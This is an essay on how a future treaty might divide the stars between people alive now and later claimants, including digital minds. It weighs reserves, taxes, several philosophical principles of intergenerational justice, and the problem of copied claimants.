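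Founders could keep giving after their first gift, but they would give up more than people who leave bequests do now. Someone who leaves a house to a daughter no longer needs it, whereas an undying parent gives up something he could use himself. The critic thinks this sacrifice could be very large, since physical resources ultimately limit how long a mind can run. On that view, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one, and a parent who gave away half of his galaxies would lose half of his remaining life.

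If owners want far less than their stars can provide, giving is much easier. Someone content with a single star forever could give away the other 99,999,999 of their original 100 million and lose nothing they wanted. The critic accepts that people soon tire of extra mansions, but doubts that they tire of extra years of life. We know very little about what people would want after living for a million years, so planners can't safely assume either that owners would keep everything or that they would give most of it away.

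### Who should pay for future people?

The objections to private ownership so far have been practical, but the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also has a moral one. In *evhub's Shortform*, he considers how to divide resources after AI transforms the world. He thinks even an equal division among all current humans would be a moral catastrophe, because it would make them oligarchs over future people and could lock in current values. He leans towards having an aligned AI distribute resources wherever they would do the most good, without favouring people who already exist, while also rewarding people whose past actions benefited society.

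A commenter defends the equal division on the grounds that it is rational for people in the present to pursue their own aims. On this view, anyone who wants to maximise the welfare of everyone who might ever live should use their own share to do so. Demanding that others contribute would break off cooperation with them and give them reason to do the same. The commenter adds that someone can care about other people without being a utilitarian.

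This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks everybody must devote all their resources to increasing total well-being. It also has a practical advantage, since living people would have to sign any treaty. Hubinger himself acknowledges that present people might not agree to a division that gave them no priority.

The reply is less convincing against someone who thinks future people are owed part of the endowment. "Pay from your own share" makes sense once we know which share belongs to whom. Nobody made the distant galaxies, and nobody owns them yet. If newcomers have a fair claim to a third of them, leaving that third alone takes nothing that belongs to the present parties. The commenter would need a separate argument that being alive at the right time entitles people to everything.

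Another participant suggests deciding what is fair as if you did not know whether you would be an early person or a late one. You would not want the early people to take everything, in case you turned out to be late. This is a version of the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society.

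The first commenter refuses to reason from behind the veil of ignorance, for two reasons. The first is that late people may differ systematically from early ones, for instance because they have modified themselves, so perhaps neither could have been born in the other's place. This weakens the argument that it might make sense to help people who would have used similar reasoning to decide whether to help you if your positions were reversed. The second is that if there is a sound argument for helping future people, a superintelligent AI acting for the commenter would eventually recognise it, so the commenter has no need to commit now.

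Rawls uses the veil of ignorance to exclude irrelevant information. The first reason would matter if the veil were instead an insurance contract, which people join because they might need to claim on it. A judge should not favour her own brother, even if she could never have been born as the other party. People who don't care about fairness can still refuse to go behind the veil, but their refusal does not show that the division is fair.

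The second reason assumes the owners will still be able to change their decision later. If a superintelligent adviser convinces them after 1,000 years that they should have shared, they can hand over only what they have not used or irrevocably committed. A reserve would keep more resources available until then.

The veil does have a weakness here, because we have to imagine being any of the people affected, and the division itself determines how many newcomers there will be. If we count only people who come to exist, the planners could make the chance of being a newcomer almost zero by giving the galaxies to owners who want no children. If we count everyone who might have existed, we have to decide what to give people who will never be born. The veil is easier to use once we know roughly how many newcomers to expect, but it doesn't help us decide how many there should be.

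### Ten billion equal shares

Suppose ten billion people divide the endowment equally, and each provides for any newcomers they create from their own share. Then 1% of them, or 100 million people, each create a billion successors and give them everything they own. The other 99% create nobody and keep their shares.

There are now 10¹⁷ newcomers, ten million for each original owner. Together they hold 1% of the endowment, so each has one-billionth of an original share. They would have less if their creators kept anything back.

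Newcomers would still be very rich by our standards. If the endowment contains 10¹⁸ stars, an original share is 100 million stars, and each newcomer gets a tenth of a star. By the earlier estimates, a tenth of a star could sustain at least a hundred trillion human lives over the remaining life of the universe. That should satisfy anyone who thinks we owe future people only a decent minimum, at least as far as material goods are concerned.

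But someone who cares about equality would object strongly, and so would the critic of AI 2040. If lifespan is proportional to resources, a newcomer would run out of energy a billion times sooner than an owner who kept a full share. The table shows the effect of a single tax on the 99% who kept their full shares, with the proceeds split equally among the newcomers.

| Tax on the 99% | Newcomers' part of the endowment | Stars per newcomer | Stars per taxed owner |
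|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 1% | 2% | 0.2 | 99 million |
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 | 90 million |
| 50% | 50.5% | 5 | 50 million |
| enough to make everyone equal | almost 100% | 10 | 10 |

A 10% tax would make each newcomer about eleven times richer and leave the owners with 90 million stars each. Owners who might accept that tax would fight hard against full equality, because it would leave them with ten.

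Owners taxed to support newcomers could reasonably object that they did not decide to create 10¹⁷ people, and that if others can create people at the owners' expense, there may be no end to it. Requiring creators to provide for newcomers from their own shares would prevent this, but it would also make a newcomer's prospects depend entirely on her creator, though she had no more say in her creation than the taxed owners did.

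In this example, the rule would waste 99% of the endowment's potential if value is proportional to resources and only the 1% use theirs well. Another participant in the Hubinger exchange is more optimistic and thinks equal property rights plus normal capitalism might achieve a fifth or a tenth of the value of the best possible arrangement, partly based on a guess that about 10% of people would think carefully about how to use their resources.

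Hubinger worries that competition would eliminate even these people, because owners who spent their resources on flourishing lives would fall behind owners who reinvested everything in getting more. The reply is that competition matters much less once everyone has secure title to their stars, which is an advantage of dividing everything early. If planners instead awarded each new shell of space through open competition, those who had reinvested most of their first share might win the next shell. The critic sees a version of this problem and would adjust later rounds for people who had used their resources to enhance themselves.

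### Taxing the owners

Goldstein and Salib would expect democratic governments to step in long before newcomers became desperate. They draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

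Relatively small taxes could provide for people at first. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* estimates that redistributing 1% of wealth after 100-fold growth, or 0.0001% after million-fold growth, would keep people without investments as well off as they are now. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%. But the estimate covers only people who are already alive. If the population also grew a million-fold, keeping everyone at today's average would take all the new wealth.

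If the newcomers in the example could vote, they would have an overwhelming majority. Goldstein and Salib do not think all of them should have equal votes. They worry that people could buy elections by making AI voters who shared their preferences, so they suggest safeguards such as capping the total share of votes held by AI systems or limiting how fast they can reproduce. A cap may be necessary, but it would also make voting a weaker protection for newcomers. If all 10¹⁷ newcomers were digital and their votes together counted for at most 10% of the total, the original owners could refuse any tax.

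The threat of revolt might not help them either. Goldstein and Salib consider that governments might use AI to make revolution impossible, but reply that new technology may also make powerful weapons more widely available, and that poor AI systems may want redistribution themselves. Their reply is plausible on a single planet, but less so when the owners are in other galaxies, millions of light-years from the people who want to tax them.

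Distance would also make ordinary tax collection very slow. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that public goods would be hard to fund in a universe without a common government, since states now fund them through compulsory taxes. It lists setting resources aside for impartial moral purposes as one possible public good on a galactic scale. Private agreements would be fragile too. One party could honour a bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated, and the cheat's other trading partners might find out even later.

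The present parties could deal with some of this by writing the tax into the original treaty while everyone is still close together. For example, each owner might have to release 1% of their unused stars to newcomers every thousand years. This would be a form of the conditional ownership described earlier, and its success would depend on how reliably someone could enforce it.

Under a tax, newcomers get nothing until someone takes resources from an owner who may have been using them for a thousand years. A reserve sets the resources aside in advance, so newcomers will get them unless someone takes them first. Both need enforcement, but a tax must be enforced against established owners every time a payment is due.

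### Born inside somebody else's share

The 10¹⁷ newcomers in the example live on property that belonged to their creators. The creators might have given it to them, or kept ownership and set the rules. A creator who owned every star within reach would be landlord, employer and government to a billion people. Hubinger's word "oligarch" would describe such a creator even if the original shares were equal.

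A state could hold a share in the same way. Suppose an autocracy will join a treaty to slow the development of superintelligence only if it gets a tenth of the endowment and a promise that nobody will interfere there. Other governments might accept this to avoid a war. On the earlier estimate, that tenth could support 10³⁴ biological lives, all lived under rules that others negotiated before those people were born.

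Goldstein and Salib think one of democracy's main strengths is that voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies. They think this will matter more in the far future, when a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer. They also doubt that values will become locked in worldwide, because that seems to require a single institution with uncontested power, which democracies are designed to prevent. But an autocracy could lock in its rules at home without uncontested power over the whole universe, if it joined a treaty in which many equal parties promised to leave each other alone.

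The non-identity problem might excuse the signing of such a treaty, but it does not excuse how the rulers treat their subjects after birth.

The principle that people may pursue their own aims with their own shares lets them use a star for their own purposes, but it does not entitle them to rule the people who live around it. The treaty could give the autocracy its stars on condition that residents had certain rights, such as the right to own property and to leave. The critic of AI 2040 strongly supports the scenario's proposal for universal rights. Forethought's essay considers putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe to prevent anarchy between galaxies, and the same system could in principle check that residents were free to leave. An autocracy might refuse to sign on those terms, and the other parties would then have to decide how much to concede for peace.

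A right to leave also does little for someone with nowhere to go. If living owners hold every star, an emigrant needs one of them to let her in, and a billion emigrants need owners willing to take them all. Planners could set aside places where anyone might settle, but a single distant galaxy would not be much use. Someone born a billion light-years away would need at least a billion years to reach it, and the expansion of the universe might make it unreachable. A reserve meant as a refuge would have to consist of many smaller areas scattered among the private shares.

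## How large a share would different principles reserve?

Philosophers have proposed several principles for dividing resources between generations, mostly with farmland, oil or savings in mind. Applied to stars, these principles imply reserves ranging from nothing to everything except a small fraction of one star.

### Equal shares for everyone

The simplest principle gives the same amount to everyone who will ever exist. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, William MacAskill asks whether all people should get equal shares of space and, if so, what that would mean for future generations, past generations and digital people. He writes that he has no good answers.

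If there are 10²⁰ reachable stars, which is the high estimate, and each gives off about 10⁴⁴ joules over its life, roughly as much as the Sun will, the endowment contains 10⁶⁴ joules. Dividing it equally among 10³⁵ biological people would give each person 10²⁹ joules, about four minutes of the Sun's output or 160 million years of the world's present energy use. With 10⁵⁸ digital minds instead, each would get 10⁶ joules, about a tenth of the energy in a person's daily food.

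A digital mind could live for 100 years on a million joules only if its hardware were extremely efficient. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a million joules would power it for 14 hours. The hardware would have to do the brain's work with about 1/60,000 of the energy.

With either number of claimants, the living would get almost none of the total. At 10²⁹ joules each, eight billion people would together hold eight millionths of one star's energy. At 10⁶ joules each, their combined share would last seven minutes at the world's current rate of energy use.

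Giving everyone an equal share does not determine the size of a reserve without a rule about who counts. The figures 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ count possible lives over all time, and how many people ever live depends partly on how the stars are divided. Counting everyone who could exist would reserve nearly everything for people who may never be born. If only people who will exist count, their number has to be guessed in advance.

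The table shows how much the reserved share depends on that rule. The first three rows assume that the population stays at eight billion and that each person lives for 100 years.

| Who counts, besides the eight billion people alive now | Later claimants | Stars per person | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People born in the next 100 years | 8 billion | 6 billion | 50% |
| People born in the next 1,000 years | 80 billion | 1.1 billion | 91% |
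| People born in the next million years | 80 trillion | 1.2 million | 99.99% |
| Every possible biological life | 10³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | all but eight millionths of a star |
| Every possible digital life | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁻³⁸ | all but 10⁻²⁸ of a star |

The choice of rule changes living people's shares proportionally far more than it changes the size of the reserve. Counting a million years of births instead of a thousand raises the reserve from 91% to 99.99%, but divides each living person's share by about 900.

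A planner could reserve shares only for what Floris calls "expected persons", future people who are sufficiently likely to exist. This rule would probably include people on Earth in the next few centuries and leave out most of the 10³⁵. The planner would still have to set the minimum probability.

The rule also has to cover the dead, who number more than 100 billion. In an equal division among everyone born so far, they would get over 90% of the stars. Floris thinks we can owe the dead some things, such as respect for their wishes, but it is hard to know how most of them would have wanted their share of the stars used.

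### Leaving enough and as good

John Locke argued in 1689 that a person may make common land his own by working it, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. He compared this to drinking from a river, where one man can drink deeply and take nothing from others because they still have the whole river.

If the supply is fixed and new claimants keep arriving, Locke's condition seems to rule out taking anything. Robert Nozick explained why in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Eventually someone finds nothing left to take. Whoever took the last piece failed to leave her enough, so that taking was illegitimate. But then whoever took the piece before it left the last taker nothing he could legitimately take, so that taking was illegitimate too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taking, including the first. On this reading, the present parties would have to reserve everything.

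Nozick preferred a weaker condition, which lets people take something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned and open to use. The size of the reserve then depends on what a newcomer could have done with an unowned galaxy. With advanced technology, she could have done a lot, since she could have had a galaxy to herself by sending a probe. Forethought's paper on preparing for rapid AI progress estimates that about ten billion galaxies are within reach. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute.

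The galaxies would not stay open to claims for long, though. If each of the eight billion people alive took one galaxy, two billion would be left. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, newcomers would claim the rest in about 15 years, and anyone born later would find none left even without a treaty. Nozick's condition would therefore protect only the first two billion newcomers and require a reserve of about 20%. If, without a treaty, one fast company would have sent probes to all ten billion galaxies in the first week, newcomers would lose nothing to a treaty and the required reserve would fall to zero.

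Locke's river suggests another arrangement, in which the present parties lease stars instead of owning them. A star shines whether or not anybody catches its light, so someone who uses this year's light takes nothing from people born in a thousand years. Permanent ownership would hurt them, and so would taking the star apart to store its fuel. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a 1,000-year lease on a similar star would use one five-millionth of its remaining light and reserve the rest.

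Thomas Jefferson held this kind of view about land and laws. In a letter to James Madison that Forethought quotes, he wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. On that view, the present parties could not give themselves galaxies forever, nor could they create a permanent reserve, since each later generation could abolish it.

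### A share of nature for every generation

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. In Hillel Steiner's version, each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of those resources, and anyone who holds more owes the difference to a common fund.

Suppose N₀ founders divide the endowment equally, and the number of claimants, all with equal entitlements, later grows to N. Each founder then holds 1/N₀ of the total but is entitled to only 1/N, so together the founders owe a fraction 1 − N₀/N of everything. If N is ten times N₀, the founders owe 90%. Reserving that share at the start would spare them from having to hand it over later.

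Left-libertarians disagree about whether this covers people not yet born. Steiner accepts the will theory of rights, which makes it hard for anyone to hold a right against people who died before she was born. Peter Vallentyne is more open to rights that protect interests, and future people can have interests. The disagreement would matter less if founders lived for thousands of years, because a newcomer could then claim her share from them directly.

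In *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, Dennis (2014) argues that members of future generations are as entitled to natural resources as we are. Anyone who destroys or degrades resources would have to compensate them with goods equally useful for living well. Each generation would inherit a "Commonwealth" of natural resources plus this compensation.

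On Dennis's principle, a founder could burn half of a star's fuel and still leave newcomers what they are owed if he also invented a computer that needed half as much energy, because the remaining fuel could then run as many minds as the whole star could have before. He could not repeat this forever, because physics limits how efficient a computer can be. And if someone else would soon have invented the same computer, newcomers could reasonably object that he had compensated them with something they were going to get anyway.

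Egalitarians also have to decide what should be shared equally. According to *Natural Resources*, they usually argue that people are entitled to equal benefits from natural resources, not equal amounts of the resources themselves. *On Environmental Justice, Part II* likewise proposes that present and future people share property rights to the natural world equally, without dividing it physically.

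The division could depend greatly on whether individuals receive equal benefits or equal amounts of energy. The average American accounts for about 300 billion joules of energy use a year, or 3 × 10¹³ joules over a century. If a digital mind could have an equally good life on a million joules, one human life would take as much energy as 30 million digital ones. Giving each individual the same amount of energy would then favour digital minds by that factor, while giving each the same benefit would send most of the energy to humans unless digital minds outnumbered them by more than 30 million to one.

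### Just institutions and a decent minimum

John Rawls proposed a *just savings principle* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People behind his veil of ignorance would not know which generation they belonged to, so they would choose a savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under this rule, a poor society saves a little and a richer one saves more, until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation must maintain those institutions but need not make its successors richer. Rawls thought a just society did not require great wealth, and that too much could be a hindrance.

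The principle that each new community should have enough to meet its needs supports a small reserve. Each community would need enough to set up courts, schools and a working economy, and perhaps an emergency fund. One star system would probably cover this for a very large population.

However, Rawls designed the principle for generations that replace each other. If the founders are still alive in a thousand years, they and the newcomers will be contemporaries. Rawls has a much stricter rule for contemporaries, the *difference principle*, which allows economic inequality only if it benefits the worst-off. If a founder had 12.5 billion stars (an equal share for everyone alive today) and a newcomer had none, the founder would have to show that any more equal arrangement would leave the newcomer worse off. But Rawls applied the difference principle within a single society, and people in galaxies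 millions of light-years apart may not share enough institutions to count as one. His theory might therefore require founders to share generously with nearby newcomers but reserve only a little for distant ones.

A sufficiency principle is simpler. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount. At the American rate of energy use, supplying eight billion people for a million years would take about six seconds of the Sun's output. People also need materials and room to live, but even if the true requirement were a thousand times larger, it would equal less than two hours of the Sun's output.

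Guaranteeing enough for everyone requires almost no reserve for a population like today's, and becomes demanding only for astronomically large populations. At 3 × 10¹³ joules per life, the whole endowment could support about 3 × 10⁵⁰ lives, which is far more than 10³⁵ but far fewer than 10⁵⁸. To guarantee a minimum to every possible digital mind, planners would have to set that minimum much lower or limit how many minds people could create.

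They might also set the minimum too low by using today's standards. People in rich countries rarely die of famine now, but *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* points out that some still die because of poverty, for example through rationed medication or untreated illness. Someone in 1500 who tried to define "enough" for the twenty-first century would not have listed insulin. A larger reserve would let later people raise the minimum when they discover new needs.

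### What the powerful would leave

In practice, the present parties might divide the stars according to bargaining power. In standard bargaining theory, nobody accepts less than they could get without a deal, and the parties split whatever they gain by cooperating. People who do not yet exist can't vote, fight or withhold their labour, so they get nothing unless one of the parties wants to provide for them.

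*Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the partition of the Americas as a precedent. Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, only the accounts of a single voyage. Their treaty exempted land that already had a Christian ruler, but it gave no such protection to the millions of people living in the Americas. Future claimants would be even easier to ignore, because they could not speak for themselves as those people could have.

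Governments are already making broad claims to space. In *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, Dinner (2026) reports that the US president called space a frontier for all humanity while asserting America's right to develop and settle the Solar System under US law. MacAskill thinks the default is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. Forethought's paper adds that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, which would make early claims hard to reverse.

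Self-interested parties could still agree to set aside a reserve. The same paper suggests that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could therefore agree to share before either knew who would win, though the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. That agreement would protect only the two countries, but if both care little about the difference between 20% and 10%, a mediator could ask each to put half of its guaranteed share into a reserve.

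Trade could also enlarge the reserve. *Stratified utopia* describes an outcome in which ordinary human values shape what happens near Earth, while more exotic values shape distant galaxies and the far future. Suppose people who want a reserve hold a tenth of the bargaining power. If most others care mainly about places near Earth, they might give up nearly all the distant galaxies in exchange for the reserve supporters' claims near Earth. The reserve could then be much larger than 10%. Its supporters would face competition, however, and one participant in the discussion expects many rival groups with long-term aims to divide the distant galaxies.

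According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the space supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide how space is divided, they will spend the crucial years competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. An early agreement to reserve 90% would leave only a tenth to compete for, provided that the competitors believed the reserve would last.

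### Stopping at one eighth

Elvis and Milligan (2019) also consider early agreement important. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, they propose that humanity use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. The other seven eighths would stay as wilderness, open to visitors and scientists but closed to industry.

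Their reasoning depends on doubling times. If use of new materials grows by 3.5% a year, about as fast as iron use has grown since the start of the Industrial Revolution, it doubles every 20 years. They estimate that a space economy would reach one eighth of the available material after about 400 years. Three more doublings would then take it to a quarter, a half and all of the material in only 60 years.

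Elvis and Milligan treat those 60 years as time to slow down before reaching the limit. People are bad at judging exponential growth, so they tend to notice a limit only when it is very close. Their example is the two dozen rabbits that settlers released in Australia in 1859, which became 22 million in six years. A bit less than a year before the end of that period, three doublings earlier, there were fewer than three million, and the problem would have looked much smaller.

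Finding more material would not delay exhaustion for long. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may contain ten times the resources of the main asteroid belt. At 3.5% growth, those resources would last only about another 60 years. The much more distant Oort cloud would add about 80 years.

They also have a reason not to set the limit below one eighth. Someone who warns of exhaustion many doublings in advance may get the date badly wrong and lose credibility, because small differences in growth rates add up. Over a century, an economy growing at 3.5% a year becomes about 60% larger than one growing at 3%. The limit also leaves plenty to use, since they calculate that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known iron ore reserves.

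The limit would bind later generations too, so the seven eighths are not exactly a reserve for future claimants. Later generations would benefit by inheriting an economy that can still stop growing in time. But Elvis and Milligan would consider lifting the limit once humanity had a reliable way to stop growing, so a later generation might eventually open the wilderness.

The argument for stopping at one eighth does not carry over neatly to galaxies. At 3.5% growth, an economy using one star's resources would need 10²⁰ stars after 66 doublings, or about 1,300 years, but nobody could reach even a billionth of them in that time. Once settlers are travelling as fast as they can, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so settlers who stopped at one eighth would need as long again to reach the rest, possibly billions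 of years.

But growth could still use up all of a single star system's resources within centuries. The one-eighth rule therefore makes more sense as a condition on each system's owner than as a fraction of all the galaxies.

### Weighing the living against newcomers

The people alive at the first division have needs that are certain, and Floris would put those needs ahead of equally weighty interests of future people. But as the energy figures show, meeting them takes very little. The priority is also temporary, since people born later will have the same moral status as the founders once they exist. When a second tranche is released, the founders could not claim priority over anyone born in the meantime.

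The living also bear the risk of developing superintelligence, and Bostrom and colleagues argue that they should share in the benefits for that reason. US government agencies value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. At that rate, compensation for a 10% risk of death would be roughly $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion for everyone alive. This is about 70 years of present world output, but only 7% of a single year's output if the economy grew a thousandfold. The official figure comes from very small risks, and people would rightly demand much more to accept a large one. Even so, it is hard to justify 12.5 billion stars each as compensation for this risk.

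Planners have to offer the living something because any treaty needs their consent. People who dislike the terms can refuse to sign or can break them later. But needing their consent doesn't show that they deserve a share, just as needing a kidnapper's agreement to free a hostage doesn't show that he deserves the ransom. A better argument from consent is that people should have a say in rules they will live under for thousands of years, though this applies equally to newcomers, who will live under the same rules for just as long.

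Future claimants seem to have a stronger case because there would be more of them, but some philosophers reject adding up claims like this. T. M. Scanlon, for example, compares complaints one person at a time, so a billion minor complaints can't outweigh one serious one. Newcomers would do well even on this test, because someone born with no stars has a more serious complaint than a founder who gets 1.25 billion instead of 12.5 billion. The number of newcomers would then affect how much planners must set aside, since a few would need only a few stars while trillions might need whole galaxies.

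Future people and digital minds have no say in how much is reserved for them, which is a reason to distrust a low figure chosen by people who gain from it. It is also a reason to err on the high side, since a reserve that proves too large is easier to correct than one that proves too small. But their lack of a say doesn't imply any particular fraction.

How much a reserve would hurt the living depends on how much they gain from additional resources. Suppose each tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount to a person's well-being. A founder with 12.5 billion stars has about 4 × 10⁴⁰ times the energy an American uses in a century, a difference of between 40 and 41 tenfold increases. Reserving 90% of the endowment would leave the founder with a tenth as much energy, which undoes only one of those increases.

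| Reserve | Stars for each living person | Loss if each tenfold increase adds the same | Loss if well-being is proportional to energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 billion | 0.7% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.25 billion | 2.5% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 12.5 million | 7% | 99.9% |
| all but one star each | 1 | 25% | almost 100% |

Under the first assumption, a reserve would help newcomers far more than it would hurt founders. Giving one star to a newcomer with only enough for an ordinary life multiplies their resources by ten about 30 times over, while a founder with billions of stars loses almost nothing. Under the second, which fits the view that more energy just provides more years of life, moving a star from a founder to a newcomer leaves total well-being unchanged. The case for a reserve would then have to rest on fairness between people rather than on efficiently improving lives.

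### One star for everyone alive

A compromise might satisfy most of these reasons. Suppose the treaty gives one star to each person alive and reserves the other 99.99999999% of stars for newcomers. The living would need eight billion stars, less than a tenth of the Milky Way, so they could all stay in this galaxy. One star has enough energy to run a mind that uses as much power as a human brain for about 10³⁵ years, if its owner could store the energy. That would cover everyone's needs and compensate them generously for the risks. On the first assumption in the table, the living would also get three quarters of what they could gain by taking everything.

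People who want to live as long as physics allows would object that one star is a tiny part of what they could have had. So would people who hope to fill galaxies with flourishing lives and don't trust a later institution to do it. People who hold the total view would also worry that stars would shine unused.

Powerful states would have a more practical objection to a plan that gave them one star per person: a government that thought it could seize a galaxy would see little reason to sign. China and India would get about 1.4 billion stars each, and the United States about 340 million. Planners could win such governments over with a larger early share. If they set aside 1% of the endowment for this, they could hand out a hundred million stars for every star in the basic plan and still reserve 99%. This would reward countries for being dangerous, so only securing peace could justify it.

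Some egalitarians would object that the living were still taking too much, since one star is 10¹⁵ times what each person would get if resources were divided equally among all the biological people who could ever live. The living could reply that most of those people will probably never exist, and that if far more arrive than expected, they can use the reserve. Goldstein and Salib's supporters would object that the living were taking too little, since they expect markets and taxes to provide for newcomers without any reserve.

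Future claimants would have reason to object if long-lived founders could also collect a full share of every later tranche. The treaty could prevent this by deducting what people already hold from what they can claim later. Founders might then try to evade the rule by creating newcomers to claim shares on their behalf.

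## What happens when claimants can be copied or designed?

The ability to copy or design digital minds is dangerous for a reserve in which everyone who comes to exist is entitled to something. A founder who wants relatives to claim shares on his behalf has to wait nine months for a baby and about two decades for an adult. If he could make digital minds, he could copy an adult as fast as a computer copies a file, provided he had the hardware to run the copy. He might also be able to choose what the new claimant wanted.

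### Why digital minds could have unusually strong claims

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, getting far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. Two of these, fast reproduction and low running costs, matter on almost any theory of well-being. A few digital minds could multiply until they ran out of hardware, and outnumber humans within a fraction of a lifetime. They would not need food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. Anyone sharing out scarce energy according to how much good it does would then have a strong reason to favour the digital minds.

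Because digital minds are easy to reproduce, they are also easy to replace. A company could delete an older mind and run a newer one on the same hardware, so there might be enormous numbers of adult minds with very short lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on some views, dying young is a large loss for a being that could have lived for ages. These minds might therefore have an especially strong claim to the resources they need to go on living.

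Other routes are more speculative. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. The designer of a digital mind would not have to preserve that imbalance, or the boredom that dulls repeated pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that human-sized minds are the most efficient. The best use of resources might be a few giant minds or a vast number of tiny ones. This complicates any rule that gives each mind the same share, since it raises the question of whether a giant mind deserves more than a tiny one.

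Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources: 100% to humans, 100% to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be at least 90% as desirable, from an ordinary human point of view, as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

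The 90% figure is a judgement, but it fits the assumption that each tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Cutting humanity's share to 0.01% then undoes four of about forty tenfold increases, so humans lose roughly 10% of their well-being. If well-being is instead proportional to energy, they lose 99.99% of it, which makes the compromise terrible for them.

On the low estimate of 10¹⁸ stars, 0.01% would still give eight billion people 12,500 stars each. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest other minimum shares, with less confidence in the larger ones. Everyone might get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which is 1,000 stars each and 0.0008% in total, or the humans alive at the time might together control a significant fraction, such as 10%. These two totals differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so they are better read as illustrations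 than as recommendations.

All of them fix the human share in advance. If a treaty instead promised every eventual claimant an equal share, the human share would depend on how many other claimants someone had created.

### A trillion copies before the count

Suppose ten billion people are waiting for a tranche of 10¹⁷ stars, a tenth of the endowment on the low estimate. The treaty promises an equal share to every mind that exists on the day of release, so each person expects ten million stars. The evening before, one woman makes a trillion digital copies of herself. She and her copies are now about 99% of the 1.01 trillion claimants.

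| Copies she makes | Her lineage's part of the tranche | Stars for her lineage | Stars for each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00000001% | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| 10 billion | 50% | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 99,000 |

Nobody has broken the rule, and every claimant gets the same 99,000 stars. But if the copies share her aims, they can pool what they receive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, expect that AI systems that counted as persons could split into any number of duplicates and later merge back into a single agent. If the copies merged, one agent could hold the shares of a trillion claimants.

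The scheme would also take little energy. If each copy used 20 watts, as a human brain does, a trillion copies would use roughly as much power as the world does today. That is one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output, so anyone who had received a single star from an earlier tranche could easily power them.

Other people would expect this. If all ten billion made a trillion copies each, every lineage would be back at ten million stars. The 10²² new minds would each get a hundred-thousandth of a star, and would have been created mainly because of a rule about counting. Anyone who had refused to make copies would also get a hundred-thousandth of a star.

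Shulman and Bostrom find the same problem in proposals for a universal basic income. If digital minds reproduce quickly and have an equal right to the payment, it will shrink until a human can't live on it. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would also favour digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. They conclude in *Propositions* that a society with digital minds would have to regulate reproduction soon if it wanted to keep a safety net.

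The copies may be genuine claimants. Each of them might be conscious, with its own plans for the next thousand years, and none of them asked to be part of the woman's scheme. Giving them nothing would stop her from profiting, but it would also leave a trillion people destitute for something she did.

### Counting copies, or counting families

One objection to releasing space in shells is that people would clone themselves to win the later rounds. The critic who proposed the shells replied that clones could count as part of the same entity. This seems right for copies made the evening before a round, because they share the original's memories and plans and have hardly lived apart from it.

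But the rule becomes harder to defend over time, as copies diverge from the original. A copy that leaves for another galaxy and lives there for a thousand years may have less in common with the original than two strangers on Earth have with each other. Identical twins each get a full vote, even though they began as one embryo. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance of a system as a separate subject, though it allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole.

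It can also be unclear where one digital mind ends and another begins. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls this the individuation problem. A language model runs many conversations at once, on many chips in different data centres, and it is hard to say which of these processes would belong to the same mind, if the model has any minds at all. A single model might therefore be one claimant or as many claimants as it has conversations.

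A maker could also evade the rule by giving each copy a different favourite colour, childhood and sense of humour, and keeping only its loyalty to her the same. Under a test for similarity, the copies would all count as distinct.

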